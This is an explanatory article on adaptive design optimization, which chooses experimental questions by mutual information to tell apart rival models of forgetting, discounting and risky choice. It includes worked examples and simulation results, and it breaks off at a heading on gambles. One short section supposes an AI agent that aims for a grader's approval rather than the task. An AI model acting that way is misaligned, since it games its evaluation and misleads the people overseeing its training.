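# Adaptive design optimization for discriminating cognitive models of human choice

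## Why rival models of memory and choice are hard to tell apart

Adaptive design optimization (ADO) is a statistical method for choosing an experiment's questions one at a time, based on the answers so far. Researchers use it to find out which of several rival models of the same behavior produced the answers. Before each question, a computer estimates how much the answer to every candidate question would reveal on average. The usual measure is mutual information, which here is the expected fall in uncertainty about which model is true. The researcher asks the question with the highest estimate, updates the probability of each model, and repeats the cycle. *Better data with fewer participants and trials* (Cavagnaro, Tang and colleagues, 2009) describes how astronomers have used this approach to plan comparisons of dark-energy theories, and medical researchers to plan early drug trials. The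 same group, psychologists at Ohio State University, adopted the method because models of memory and choice based on quite different ideas about the mind tend to fit ordinary data about equally well.

### Models, noise and evidence

A cognitive model is a formula that gives the probability of each possible response to each question. It has free parameters, numbers that the theory leaves open and that differ between people, such as how fast someone forgets. The design is whatever the experimenter sets before the response, such as the delay before a memory test or the two gambles on offer.

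The formula yields a probability rather than a definite answer because people are inconsistent. A person may recall one word after ten seconds but forget the next after the same delay, or turn down a gamble and accept the identical one half an hour later. Attention drifts, some words are easier to remember than others, and two options of nearly equal value give a person little reason to prefer one. Response noise is the randomness that remains even if one knows the right model and the person's exact parameters. In a memory experiment, this noise gives the proportion correct in n tests a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true chance of recall. At p = 0.5, a hundred tests give a standard error of 0.05.

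Because of noise, an answer rarely rules out a model, so researchers use probabilities to compare models. The likelihood is the probability that a model, with particular parameter values, assigns to the observed data. The prior is the probability that the researcher gives to a model, or to a parameter value, before seeing those data, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. Bayes' rule gives the posterior by multiplying each prior by its likelihood, then rescaling the results so that they add up to one.

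Comparing whole models takes one more step because each contains many possible parameter values. The researcher averages each model's likelihood over its prior on the parameters, and the ratio of the two averages is the Bayes factor. A Bayes factor of 10 means that the data are ten times as probable under the first model as under the second, and it multiplies the researcher's prior odds in favor of the first model by ten. Unlike a comparison of best fits, averaging penalizes very flexible models. Such a model can nearly always fit the data well with some parameter values, but it fits badly with many others, and these lower its average.

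### Three families of formulas

Retention models describe how the chance of recalling something falls with the time t since learning. Cavagnaro, Pitt and Myung, in *Adaptive Design Optimization in Experiments with People*, set three of them against one another:

- power: p = a(t + 1)^(−b)
- exponential: p = a·e^(−bt)
- hyperbolic: p = a/(1 + bt)

In each formula, a is the chance of recall at zero delay and b governs the speed of forgetting. The 1 in the power formula keeps the probability of recall from exceeding 1 at very short delays. The formulas differ in how the rate of forgetting changes as a memory ages. Under the exponential, the fractional rate of loss is a constant b, so memory loses the same fraction of what is left every second. The rate is b/(t + 1) under the power formula and b/(1 + bt) under the hyperbolic, so in both of these a memory that has survived for a while becomes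 less likely to vanish in the next second. Psychologists have cared about which formula is right because each implies something different about how memory works.

Delay discounting is the tendency to value a reward less the later it comes. The exponential model gives an amount A at delay D a present value of A·e^(−kD), and the hyperbolic model gives it A/(1 + kD), where k is the person's discount rate. Only the hyperbolic model allows a preference to reverse when both rewards are delayed by the same additional time. With k = 0.25 per year, 120 dollars in a year is worth 96 dollars now, so the person takes 100 dollars today instead. If both rewards are delayed by another three years, the 120 dollars is worth 60 dollars now and the 100 dollars about 57, so the person should choose to wait for the 120. Under exponential discounting, the added delay reduces both values by the same factor, so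 the preference doesn't change.

Modelers commonly add a rule for noise in people's responses to turn values into choices. In the logistic rule, the chance of choosing the later reward is 1/(1 + e^(−s·Δ)), where Δ is its value minus the value of the sooner reward and s measures how sharply the person responds to that difference. When s is small, the chance of choosing either reward is close to 50%.

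For risky choice the older model is expected utility. A gamble that pays x with probability p, and otherwise nothing, is worth p·x^α, where α below 1 captures the fact that a second thousand dollars matters less than the first. Prospect theory replaces the probability p by a decision weight w(p). A common form of the weighting function, which *Self-Distancing Reduces Probability-Weighting Biases* takes over from the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman, is

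w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ)

With γ = 1, the weights equal the probabilities, and for simple gambles like this one prospect theory reduces to expected utility. With γ between 0 and 1, people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. At γ = 0.6, a 5 percent chance counts as about 13 percent and a 90 percent chance as about 70 percent. In studies of people, the switch from overweighting to underweighting occurs near a probability of 0.35, according to *Evolutionary selection pressures give rise to risky preferences in value-based decision-making*. The exact shape of w(p) is disputed. *Probability Weighting Functions Derived from Hyperbolic Time Discounting* compares six candidate functions on the choices of 50 people, with 165 gambles each.

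### Model mimicry in numbers

Model mimicry is one model's ability, with suitable parameters, to reproduce the responses another model generates. If a person's forgetting follows a power curve with a = 0.9 and b = 0.4, an exponential curve with a = 0.761 and b = 0.110 passes through practically the same points at 1 and 5 seconds, and so does a hyperbolic curve with a = 0.791 and b = 0.160.

| Delay in seconds | Power | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
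|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.682 | 0.682 | 0.682 |
| 3 | 0.517 | 0.547 | 0.534 |
| 5 | 0.440 | 0.439 | 0.439 |
| 10 | 0.345 | 0.253 | 0.304 |
| 20 | 0.266 | 0.084 | 0.188 |
| 40 | 0.204 | 0.009 | 0.107 |

At a delay of 3 seconds, the power and exponential curves are 0.03 apart. For that gap to equal two standard errors, a modest standard of proof, the standard error must be 0.015, which takes roughly 1,100 tests at that delay. At 40 seconds, the gap is about 0.19 and fewer than 20 tests are enough.

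Suppose the researcher starts with even odds, runs ten tests at 40 seconds, and the person recalls nothing. That outcome has a probability of 0.10 under the power curve and 0.91 under the exponential curve, so the exponential is nearly nine times better supported, with a posterior of about 0.90. Ten tests at 3 seconds with five successes would barely shift the odds, by a factor of 1.04.

Testing only at 40 seconds would not be enough to tell the models apart, because this calculation holds the parameters fixed, and in a real experiment nobody knows them. If the person recalled a fifth of the words at 40 seconds, a researcher could refit the exponential with a = 0.704 and b = 0.031. It would then match the power curve at 1 and 40 seconds but miss it in between, by 0.16 at 5 seconds and 0.17 at 10. Separating the two families therefore takes a combination of delays, and which delay is worth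 testing next depends on what the earlier results have already established.

Cavagnaro, Tang and colleagues show how this uncertainty about parameters makes it harder to choose a delay that will tell the models apart. When they confine both models to a very narrow range of parameter values, the power model predicts between 10 and 20 correct answers out of 100 at a delay of 5 seconds, and the exponential model predicts between 25 and 45. Anyone looking at the plots would choose a delay between 2 and 7 seconds. When the parameters can take any realistic value, the predictions spread out so much that nobody could find a good delay by looking at the plots.

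Choices about money have the same problem. A person who discounts exponentially and loses 20 percent of value a year treats 120 dollars in a year as worth 96 now, as the hyperbolic discounter above does. An experimenter who only asks them to choose between money today and money in a year cannot tell these two people apart, however many questions they answer. A choice between 100 dollars in three years and 120 in four can in principle distinguish them, because the exponential discounter leans towards the 100 and the hyperbolic discounter towards the 120. But the exponential discounter values the two rewards almost equally, at about 51 and 49 dollars. With a sensitivity of s = 0.1 per dollar, the chance of picking the later reward is 0.45 for the exponential discounter and 0.57 for the hyperbolic one, so it would take about 65 answers for the difference to reach two standard errors.

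For gambles, prospect theory makes the same predictions as expected utility when γ is 1, and expected utility can match prospect theory if the questions cover a narrow enough range. For example, someone who values money in proportion to its amount but weights probabilities with γ = 0.6 treats a 50 percent chance of 100 dollars as worth about 42 dollars. Expected utility with α = 0.79 and no distortion of probabilities gives the same value, and it also matches for a 50 percent chance of any other amount. The models' predictions differ for a 5 percent chance of 100 dollars, which is worth 13 dollars under prospect theory and about 2 under expected utility.

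### A century of forgetting curves

Before ADO, psychologists had worked on this problem longest in the study of retention. Hermann Ebbinghaus learned lists of nonsense syllables until he could recite them, relearned them after delays of 20 minutes to a month, and in 1885 published a formula for the time he saved in relearning. Over the next century, other researchers proposed their own formulas, each usually based on a few data sets.

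In *One Hundred Years of Forgetting*, Rubin and Wenzel (1996) fitted 105 two-parameter functions to 210 published data sets. The logarithmic function, the power function, and versions of the exponential and the hyperbolic that use the square root of time fitted best, and the data could not separate these four. Several researchers had by then argued for the power function, but the logarithm explained 1.5 percent more of the variance across the 205 data sets that did not concern autobiographical memory. An example in the same paper shows how little a good fit proves. For averaged results from classic experiments with delays of up to 18 seconds, the hyperbolic, exponential and logarithmic functions each account for 98 or 99 percent of the variance, and the power function, the worst of the four common curves on these data, accounts for 94 percent.

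Researchers had already tried the standard remedies, which Cavagnaro and colleagues list as testing more people, testing at more delays (eight, for example, where earlier studies had used five), and repeating the experiment with other tasks and populations. None of these had produced decisive evidence for one model, or even consistent results across studies.

Testing more people reduces the noise, but at a delay where the models' curves nearly coincide, there is little difference to detect. Pooling people can also mislead, because an average of curves need not have the same shape as the individual curves. If two people both forget exponentially, one at a rate of 0.05 per second and the other at 0.5, their average retention falls by 57 percent in the first five seconds, 29 percent in the next five and 23 percent in the five after that. The fast forgetter soon contributes almost nothing to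 the average, so the later part of the curve mostly reflects the slow one. The proportional loss in the pooled data therefore slows over time, as it would in a power curve, even though each person's rate is constant. *Power laws from individual differences in learning and forgetting* (2011) gives a mathematical proof that averaging can produce power functions in this way.

Adding delays helps only if the models' predictions differ at those delays. Experimenters conventionally fixed the delays in advance, bunching them near zero and spacing them roughly geometrically. One well-known series is 0, 1, 2, 4, 7, 12, 21, 35, 59 and 99. If these are read as seconds, the power and exponential curves in the table above are within 0.04 of each other at four of the ten delays (1, 2, 4 and 7), yet each of those four takes as many tests as a delay of 35 or 59.

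The most determined attempt to separate the models with more precise data was *The Precise Time Course of Retention* (Rubin, Hinton and Wenzel, 1999), which tested 100 people in each of five conditions. The researchers measured delay by the number of other items between learning and test, and gave each person 18 recall or 27 recognition tests at every delay. The data were finally precise enough to discriminate between simple functions, and they counted against all 105 of them. The power function still explained 97 percent of the variance in the recall data, but its errors were systematic. When the researchers split the participants into five groups by overall recall, all five groups fell below the fitted curve at delay 2, and 14 of the 15 points at delays 7, 12 and 21 lay above it. A sum of exponentials with five parameters fit much better, but the researchers thought it nearly certain that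 some other function with no more parameters would fit at least as well. So a large enough experiment could reject the simple curves without establishing which function was right. This is awkward for any method that compares only simple curves, since a Bayes factor ranks the candidates but doesn't show whether any of them is right.

Better statistics also failed to settle which function describes forgetting. In *The form of the forgetting curve and the fate of memories* (2011), Averell and Heathcote tested the same people from one minute to 28 days after study, collected more observations per person at each delay than earlier work had, and modeled individuals instead of averages. An exponential function fitted the individuals best, but Bayesian model selection, which takes into account how well each function can mimic the others, favored a power function for the same data.

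*Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve* reports a similar split. It fits Ebbinghaus's data and three later data sets with a two-parameter power function and with a four-parameter sum of exponentials, and every fit explains at least 97 percent of the variance. On a score that penalizes extra parameters, the power function does better for Ebbinghaus's data and the sum of exponentials does better for the other three, in one case only slightly. As late as 2024, Radvansky, Parra and Doolen examined 916 data sets from 256 papers in *Memory from nonsense syllables to novels* to find out which functions best describe forgetting, and under what conditions.

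### The same difficulty with an AI agent

The same problem arises when an AI agent's behavior in training fits several accounts of its goal. Suppose developers reward an agent whenever a grader approves its work. "It aims to do the task well" and "it aims to get the grader's approval" predict the same actions on every task that the grader judges correctly. Like the 1-second and 5-second delays, these tasks cannot separate rival explanations, so a million of them are no more informative than one hundred. A similar problem occurs in simulated learning experiments. *Computational optimization of associative learning experiments* reports that simple, hand-made designs often led the analysis to favor a simpler model when a more complex one had generated the data.

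## How the next question is chosen: the mutual-information criterion

To find the delay or the pair of rewards that best separates the models, a researcher has to assign a value to each candidate question before anyone answers it. ADO does this with a method from Bayesian decision theory, which treats a design as a gamble because the response is unknown. The models assign a probability to each possible response, so the researcher can work out what each response would be worth and average these values, weighted by probability. The idea predates its use in psychology. Kim, Pitt and colleagues (2014), in *A Hierarchical Adaptive Approach to Optimal Experimental Design*, trace it to statistical papers of the 1950s and 1960s, the earliest by Lindley in 1956, and note that machine-learning researchers study essentially the same technique under the name "active learning".

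### The expected utility of a design

Let d be a design, y a response, m one of the models and θ the parameters of that model. Suppose for a moment that m is true with parameters θ, and that the person gives response y. The local utility u(d, θ, y) is what that result would be worth to the experimenter. In reality the experimenter knows none of the three, so Cavagnaro and colleagues average over all of them:

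U(d) = Σ_m p(m) ∫∫ u(d, θ, y) p(y|θ, d) p(θ) dy dθ

The prior p(θ) weights each parameter value, p(y|θ, d) weights each response those parameters could produce, and p(m) weights each model. When the person chooses between two options, the integral over y is a sum of two terms.

Everything now depends on u. For model discrimination, Cavagnaro and colleagues use the logarithm of the true model's posterior probability divided by its prior probability:

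u = log[p(m|y, d) / p(m)]

With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. A response that raises the true model's probability from 0.5 to 0.8 provides log₂ 1.6 = 0.68 bits of information, and one that lowers it from 0.5 to 0.2 provides −1.32 bits.

This u does not contain θ, so the experimenter can average over the parameters first. That leaves each model with a single prediction for each response, p(y|m, d) = ∫ p(y|θ, d) p(θ) dθ, and the expected utility becomes

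U(d) = Σ_m Σ_y p(m) p(y|m, d) log[p(m|y, d) / p(m)]

The product p(m) p(y|m, d) is the probability that m is true and the response is y, which also equals p(y|d) p(m|y, d). Writing the logarithm of the ratio as a difference of two logarithms splits the sum in two:

U(d) = −Σ_m p(m) log p(m) + Σ_y p(y|d) Σ_m p(m|y, d) log p(m|y, d)

The first term is the entropy H(M), the usual measure of uncertainty, here about which model is true. It is 1 bit for two equally likely models, 0.72 bits when the odds are 80 to 20, and zero when one model is certain. The second term is minus the entropy that will remain after the response, averaged over the possible responses. Its symbol is H(M|Y, d). So

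U(d) = H(M) − H(M|Y, d) = I(M; Y|d)

which is the mutual information between the model and the response. H(M) is the same for every design, so the best design is the one that leaves the least uncertainty on average.

Bayes' rule gives a second form that is often easier to use. Since p(m|y, d)/p(m) equals p(y|m, d)/p(y|d), the same quantity is

I(M; Y|d) = H(Y|d) − Σ_m p(m) H(Y|m, d)

Here H(Y|d) is the entropy of the models' average prediction, with each model weighted by its current probability. The experimenter subtracts from it the average entropy of the models' separate predictions. A question therefore scores well when its answer is hard to predict without knowing which model is true, but would be easy to predict with that knowledge.

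If every model gives each of the two answers a 50 percent chance, the averaged prediction is also 50 percent, both entropy terms are 1 bit, and the score is zero. The answer is as uncertain as it can be, but all of that uncertainty is response noise. An experimenter who always asked the question with the least predictable answer would ask this one first and learn nothing about which model is right. The score is also zero if every model gives the same answer a 90 percent chance, since both terms are then 0.47 bits.

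### A choice between two sums of money

The delay-discounting models from the previous section are simple enough to work through by hand. Suppose exponential and hyperbolic discounting are equally likely, and that under both models the person values £100 in 30 days at £50, which fixes the discount rate in each formula. The chance of choosing the later reward follows the logistic rule, with s = 0.2 per pound.

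A first question offering £50 now or £100 in 30 days would yield 0 bits of information about which model is correct, because both models value the two options equally and predict a 50% chance of choosing either.

The next question could offer a choice between £13 today and £100 in 120 days. The half-value delay is 30 days, so an exponential discounter halves the £100 four times and values it at £6.25. A hyperbolic discounter divides it by 1 + 4 and values it at £20. The delayed reward is therefore worth £7 more than the immediate £13 to the hyperbolic discounter, who waits with probability 0.80. It is worth £6.75 less than the £13 to the exponential discounter, who waits with probability 0.21. There are four possible combinations of true model and choice.

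| True model | Choice | Probability | Posterior of the true model | Local utility in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic | Waits | 0.401 | 0.796 | +0.67 |
| Hyperbolic | Takes £13 | 0.099 | 0.199 | −1.33 |
| Exponential | Waits | 0.103 | 0.204 | −1.29 |
| Exponential | Takes £13 | 0.397 | 0.801 | +0.68 |

Multiplying each utility by its probability and adding the results gives 0.27 bits. The second form of the criterion gives the same value. The averaged prediction is 0.504, which has an entropy of almost exactly 1 bit. The two models' own predictions have entropies of 0.72 and 0.73, and subtracting their average from 1 bit leaves about 0.27. The score already accounts for the answers that point to the wrong model, which are about one in five.

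This question is close to the best available with £100 as the later reward. At 120 days, the two valuations differ by £13.75, within 5 pence of the largest difference at any delay, and £13 is almost midway between them.

In practice the experimenter does not know the half-value delay. Suppose it is either 30 or 10 days, with equal probability under each model. If it is 10 days, a wait of 120 days is twelve half-value delays, so the £100 is worth £7.69 under the hyperbolic model and about 2 pence under the exponential one. The probabilities of waiting are 0.26 and 0.07. Averaged over the two delays, the probability of waiting is 0.53 under the hyperbolic model and 0.14 under the exponential model. The average across the models is 0.33, which has an entropy of 0.92 bits. The two models' predictions have entropies of 1.00 and 0.58 bits, which average 0.79. The gain is the difference, 0.13 bits,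 less than half of what it was.

The question and the amount of noise in the person's choices are the same as before. The gain falls because a patient exponential discounter, who waits with probability 0.21, now looks much like an impatient hyperbolic one, who waits with probability 0.26. This similarity, called model mimicry, lowers a question's score before anyone asks it.

### From one trial to the next

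Once there is a score for each question, the experiment is a loop:

1. Compute U(d) for every candidate design, using the current probabilities of the models and their parameters.
2. Ask the question with the highest U(d) and record the response, z.
3. Update the parameters of each model: the new p(θ) is p(z|θ, d) p(θ), divided by its integral over θ.
4. Update the models: the new p(m) is p(z|m, d) p(m), divided by its sum over all the models.
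5. Use the results as the priors for the next trial, and stop when one model is probable enough or the trials run out.

Step 4 must use the prediction p(z|m, d) from before the parameter update. Otherwise the same response would count twice.

Suppose the person with the unknown half-value delay chooses to wait. The probability of the hyperbolic model rises from 0.50 to 0.79, and the probability that the half-value delay is 30 days rises from 0.50 to about 0.75 under each model. If the experimenter asked the same question again, the two models would predict waiting with probabilities of 0.67 and 0.17, a gap of 0.50, up from 0.39. If the person instead takes the £13, which is twice as likely, the probability of the hyperbolic model falls only to 0.35.

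Sloman, Cavagnaro and Broomell (2024), in *Knowing what to know*, describe the models' predictions as "a moving target" for this reason. Parameter estimation is simpler because each candidate value of θ always gives the same probability to a given answer, and only the weight on that value changes. The loop is the same, with θ in place of m in the score. *Rapid, precise, and reliable measurement of delay discounting* describes this loop for a single discounting model, where the computer sets the amounts and delays on every trial.

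A simulated memory experiment by Cavagnaro and colleagues shows how much the chosen question can change from one stage to the next. The computer generated data from an exponential model of forgetting, with 30 recall tests at each stage, and gave the exponential and power models equal starting probabilities. It first chose a delay of 16.1 seconds. The simulated person recalled seven items, and the probability of the exponential model, the true one, fell to 0.35. The next two delays were 96.4 and 96.8 seconds. Nothing was recalled at either, and the probability rose to 0.70 and then 0.98. For the fourth stage, the computer chose 4.3 seconds. An experimenter using a fixed list of delays would not have tested twice near 96 seconds and then returned to a short delay.

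*Designing optimal behavioral experiments using machine learning*, a tutorial that concentrates on designs fixed in advance, describes two practical drawbacks of adapting the questions during an experiment. The computer has to update the experiment in almost real time, and participants may behave differently if they notice that the questions depend on their choices.

### Computing the best design

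With two models, two parameter values and two answers, computing the score takes a few minutes with a calculator. Real problems involve many more combinations, and the integrals in U(d) generally have no exact solution. The simplest way to approximate them is with a grid. The experimenter lists the candidate designs, replaces each continuous parameter with a set of closely spaced values, and computes the probability of every response for every combination. This table stays the same throughout the experiment, so on each trial the computer only has to reweight it with the latest probabilities of the models and parameter values, compute each design's score, and pick the design with the highest score.

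With 20 values for each of the two parameters of the exponential forgetting curve, 50 candidate delays and 16 possible scores on a 15-word recall test, the table has 320,000 entries, which a laptop handles easily. But the table grows quickly in larger designs. In their experiments with people, Cavagnaro and colleagues chose three delays at once, each between 1 and 40 seconds, with 54 recall tests at each. Even with delays in whole seconds, there are 9,880 sets of three, each with 166,375 possible results. The computer would have to average each of the roughly 1.6 billion combinations of design and result over the parameters of three models.

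For problems of this size, the Ohio State group used a statistical method that avoids computing U(d) for any particular design. The computer treats the design as random, draws designs together with simulated parameters and responses, and favors each draw in proportion to its local utility. Cavagnaro and colleagues show that designs appear in the resulting sample with a frequency proportional to U(d), so the best design is at the peak of the distribution.

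The peak of a broad distribution can be hard to locate, so the computer then sharpens the distribution. It draws J independent sets of parameters and responses for each design and multiplies their utilities, so each design turns up with a frequency proportional to U(d)^J. A design with a utility 10 percent higher than another's turns up 1.1 times as often when J is 1, and about 117 times as often when J is 50. Raising J gradually is a form of simulated annealing. The search covers the whole range of designs at first and settles on the best region later, which reduces the risk of stopping at a local peak.

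The method requires a local utility that is never negative, but the logarithm in the mutual-information criterion can be negative. If the logarithm has a lower bound, adding a large enough constant to every utility makes them all non-negative without changing which design is best.

In 2014, Kim and colleagues wrote that parallel computing had made grids fast enough for some live experiments, and that sampling methods could be used for the others. Computation has remained the main practical obstacle. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) reviews the advances that have since eased it, including neural networks that estimate mutual information.

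### Comparing more than two models

Earlier work on optimal design had taken its utility from statistical model selection, using criteria such as minimum description length, which prefers the model that allows the shortest encoding of the data, counting the model's own complexity as part of the length. Astronomers had used the expected Bayes factor between two models. *Adaptive Design Optimization* (Cavagnaro, Myung and colleagues, 2010) uses mutual information instead. The main reason, which Cavagnaro and colleagues give in their report on the memory experiments, is that the other criteria compare models in pairs, which causes difficulties when there are more than two.

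Three models make three pairs, and five make ten. A delay that separates the power curve from the exponential may leave the hyperbolic between them, hard to tell from either. The researcher then needs a rule for combining the pairwise scores, such as taking their average or their minimum, and different rules can select different delays. Mutual information applies to any number of models without such a rule. This is easiest to see after using Bayes' rule to rewrite the local utility as

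u = −log Σ_k p(k) p(y|k, d) / p(y|m, d)

Each ratio in the sum is the Bayes factor of model k against the true model m, weighted by the current probability of k. The 2010 paper therefore treats the criterion as an extension of the Bayes factor to several models. A rival whose probability has dropped to 1 percent has almost no influence on the next question, so the question is chosen mainly to distinguish the models that are still plausible.

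Mutual information is also more practical because it averages over the parameters, so the experimenter can test one delay, update, and choose the next. Minimum description length requires each model's best-fitting parameters, which an experimenter cannot find from a single delay because many combinations of a and b produce curves through the same point. Every stage would therefore have to include several delays.

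### Planning further than one question ahead

The rule described so far accounts for only the next response. Statisticians call such a rule greedy or myopic, and the discounting example shows what it can miss.

Suppose the half-value delay is still either 30 or 10 days, and the choice is between £63 now and £100 in 10 days. If the half-value delay is 10 days, the later reward is worth exactly £50 under both models. If it is 30 days, the reward is worth £75 under one model and £79 under the other. The answer therefore gives about 0.66 bits of information about the half-value delay but only 0.0004 bits about the model, so ADO would rank this question near the bottom.

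Yet it makes the next question much better. If the person's answer suggests a half-value delay of 30 days, the experimenter can offer £13 now or £100 in 120 days. If it suggests 10 days, the experimenter can shorten the wait for the £100 to 40 days. Either way, the wait is about four times the half-value delay, where the models differ most, and the two questions together yield about 0.25 bits on average. An experimenter who follows the one-step rule, always with £100 as the later reward, starts with a question close to £13 now or £100 in 120 days and gets roughly 0.22 bits from two questions.

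To find the better plan, the computer has to work backwards. For every possible first question and every answer to it, it finds the best second question, and it then picks the first question with the highest total:

V(now) = max over d of [U(d) + the average of V(next) over the responses to d]

This is a Bellman equation, the basis of dynamic programming. With 50 candidate questions and two possible answers, planning two trials ahead takes about 100 times the computation of planning one, and planning three ahead takes about 10,000 times.

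In *Planning Beyond the Next Trial in Adaptive Experiments*, Kim, Pitt and colleagues (2017) applied dynamic programming to the measurement of perceptual thresholds, such as the faintest stimulus a person can detect, to find when planning over the whole experiment is beneficial. In an earlier talk on the work, *Dynamic programming*, Kim reported that planning beyond the next trial is unnecessary under some conditions.

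Results were more discouraging in Zhu and Gu's (2020) *Can Global Optimization Strategy Outperform Myopic Strategy for Bayesian Parameter Estimation?*, where exact two-trial planning gained information at almost the same rate as one-step choice for all three models tested. The models described drivers deciding whether a gap in traffic is large enough, visual detection, and exponential forgetting. For the forgetting model, the simulated person studied 15 words per trial for 80 trials, and the researchers repeated the experiment 5,000 times. The extra utility from planning was at most 1.4 percent of the utility of a single trial for forgetting, and less than 0.6 percent for the other two models.

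This is because the experimenter can choose the best follow-up to any first question, and in these simulations the best follow-ups were all about equally good. The combined value of the two questions therefore depended almost entirely on the first. Zhu and Gu argue that planning each further trial ahead adds even less, but their argument assumes that the small difference they found in the simulations holds at every later stage, so it is not a general proof.

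Their result covers parameter estimation and may not carry over to model discrimination. A question that reveals the half-value delay gets full credit immediately when the goal is to estimate parameters, but when the goal is to identify the model, it gets almost none until a later trial uses the answer. Total entropy, a criterion that counts both kinds of information, would rate the question higher from the start. In the example above, the one-step rule loses about 15 percent over two questions. That example has only two parameter values per model, chosen to bring out the effect, and in a longer experiment the rule's other questions would also reveal the parameters as a by-product. The one-step rule looks like a sensible compromise for most laboratory work, though there is less evidence for it in discriminating models than in measuring people.

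### Expected gain and the truth

If the experimenter's probabilities for the models, parameters and responses are right, the question chosen by this criterion will reduce uncertainty about the model at least as much, on average, as any other candidate, and will never increase it on average. *Design of Experiments via Information Theory* (2003) proves a theorem on how effective the strategy is over many trials. It also uses the approach to calculate the efficiency of the staircase method, a common procedure in perception research that makes the task harder after correct answers and easier after mistakes.

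The guarantee holds only on average, so a single answer can mislead. In the simulated memory experiment, the first result lowered the probability of the true model from 0.50 to 0.35. A good question also doesn't ensure a clear result. Cavagnaro and colleagues stress that ADO only sets up the best conditions for getting data that discriminate between the models, and that participants still have to produce those data.

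The condition about the experimenter's probabilities matters more. Sloman and colleagues write the score in a third form, as the average distance (Kullback–Leibler divergence) between the prior and the posterior. This form shows that U(d) measures how far the experimenter's beliefs should move. Whether they move towards the truth depends on whether people's answers follow the distribution the experimenter used to compute the average. The score equals the information the experimenter would gain on average over many repetitions if the prior matches the people tested, but not if the prior is misinformative.

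Suppose the experimenter is sure that the half-value delay is 30 days, but the person is a hyperbolic discounter with a half-value delay of 10 days. The experimenter offers £13 now against £100 in 120 days and expects to gain 0.27 bits. This person takes the £13 about 74 percent of the time, and on the first trial that choice raises the probability of the exponential model, which is the wrong one, from 0.50 to 0.80. The average local utility for this person is −0.81 bits, even though the experimenter's calculation rated the question highly.

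The list of models also limits the guarantee. The designs are optimal for telling apart the models the researcher entered at the start. Cavagnaro and colleagues point out that a set of delays that is ideal for separating the power, exponential and hyperbolic curves may be poor for separating a power curve from a logarithmic one.

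## Simulations: does the method recover the model that generated the data?

When a person answers questions about delays or gambles, the true model is unknown, so researchers can't check whether the posterior favors the right one. Simulation makes this check possible. In a model-recovery test, the researcher picks one of the candidate models, fixes its parameters, and has a computer draw noisy responses from it. The researcher then analyzes the responses as if a person had given them and checks whether the posterior concentrates on the model that produced them.

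The test is only convincing if each candidate model generates the data in turn, because a procedure that always selected the exponential model would get a perfect score on data from that model. It also needs many repetitions. *Computational optimization of associative learning experiments* reports 256 simulated experiments for every combination of design and true model, so the share of correct selections has a standard error of at most about 3 percentage points. These simulations were separate from those used to search for the best design, which generated 32 data sets from each candidate at each of 300 steps. New simulations are useful because the design that scores highest in such a search may have done so partly by luck.

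A failed recovery test is more informative than a passed one. In simulation, every assumption in the analysis holds exactly, so a design that cannot recover the model there is unlikely to recover it with human participants. *Designing optimal behavioral experiments using machine learning* therefore treats the test as a critical step before any real experiment. If the test fails, researchers should revise the models, since running the experiment anyway would probably waste resources.

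### Recovering a forgetting curve

In 2009, Cavagnaro and colleagues compared ADO with two other ways of choosing delays, using the memory simulation in which ADO tested at 16.1, 96.4, 96.8 and 4.3 seconds. The true exponential curve had a = 0.7103 and b = 0.0833, so the simulated person recalled about 71 percent of items immediately, 19 percent after 16 seconds and practically none after 96. In each stage, ADO ran all 30 tests at one delay. A random design also used one delay per stage, drawn at random from between 0 and 100 seconds. A fixed design ran three tests at each of the ten conventional delays from 0 to 99 seconds.

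ADO raised the probability of the exponential model past 0.95, to 0.98, after three stages (90 tests). The random design needed six stages (180 tests) to reach 0.90. Cavagnaro and colleagues conclude that experiments without ADO took twice as many tests to produce similar evidence. If anything, this understates ADO's advantage, because a probability of 0.98 is odds of 49 to 1, while 0.90 is only 9 to 1.

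The early drop to 0.35 came from the priors rather than bad luck. Cavagnaro and colleagues gave the exponential model's b a prior with a mean of about 0.012, under which a value as high as the true 0.083 had roughly a one in a thousand chance. The exponential model therefore initially predicted about 17 correct answers out of 30 at 16.1 seconds, while the power model predicted about 12. The true curve yields between five and six on average. The simulated person got seven, which was closer to the power model's prediction. That result also shifted the parameter estimates toward fast forgetting. The long delays then separated the models, because a power curve still predicts some recall after 96 seconds.

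This simulation is a limited test of recovery because it uses one true model with one set of parameters, and the reported probabilities come from typical runs. Cavagnaro and colleagues repeated the simulations several times and found that the random design occasionally chose good delays and that unlikely responses sometimes hindered ADO, but they do not say how often either happened. They call the simulation a proof of concept, the term also used for the memory example in Cavagnaro and colleagues' 2010 paper on the mutual-information criterion.

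Sanchez, Daunizeau and colleagues (2014), in *Toward a New Application of Real-Time Electrophysiology*, tested the other case by simulating people who forget along a power curve. They drew different parameters for each of 30 simulated people. The computer chose the delay with the lowest approximate bound on the chance of selecting the wrong model, instead of maximizing mutual information.

| Simulation | Adaptive delays | Ten fixed delays | Random delays |
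|---|---|---|---|
| Cavagnaro and colleagues, exponential true, typical run | Above 0.95 after 3 stages | Similar evidence after about 6 stages | 0.90 after 6 stages |
| Sanchez and colleagues, power true, average of 30 people | 0.95 after about 3 stages | 0.95 after 7 stages | Below 0.95 after 10 stages |

The adaptive delays in the second simulation clustered at the two ends of the permitted range and between 10 and 20 seconds. They averaged 19.2 seconds, against 24 for the fixed design and 49.3 for the random one, so the adaptive experiment involved less waiting as well as fewer tests. Two research groups got similar results with different true models and different criteria, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from adapting the delays and little from the exact score. But even with an average of 0.95 across 30 people, the wrong model could have won for one or two of them.

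### A test with five models

Sanchez and colleagues counted the failures in a second, harder simulation. The candidates were five models of how the brain learns the frequency of a rare stimulus, and the simulated data were EEG responses. One model did not learn. The other four were the combinations of slow or fast learning, with or without tracking how changeable the environment is. Each model generated data for 15 simulated people, with 350 trials each.

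One of the comparison designs showed the rare stimulus on 20 percent of trials throughout. Another raised the rate from 10 to 30 percent in the middle of the experiment and then lowered it back to 10. A run counted as conclusive if the true model's probability reached 0.95. Of the 75 runs, 2 were inconclusive with the adaptive design, 11 with the varying design and 37 with the constant design. The constant design did badly because models with and without the further ability make different predictions only when the rate changes. For each of the two slow-learning models, the true model's average probability across 15 simulated people reached 0.95 only with the adaptive design.

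A run that strongly favored a wrong model would count as inconclusive, so the figures do not separate wrong results from truly inconclusive ones. With the adaptive design, though, the two together made up less than 3 percent of runs.

### Choices between gambles

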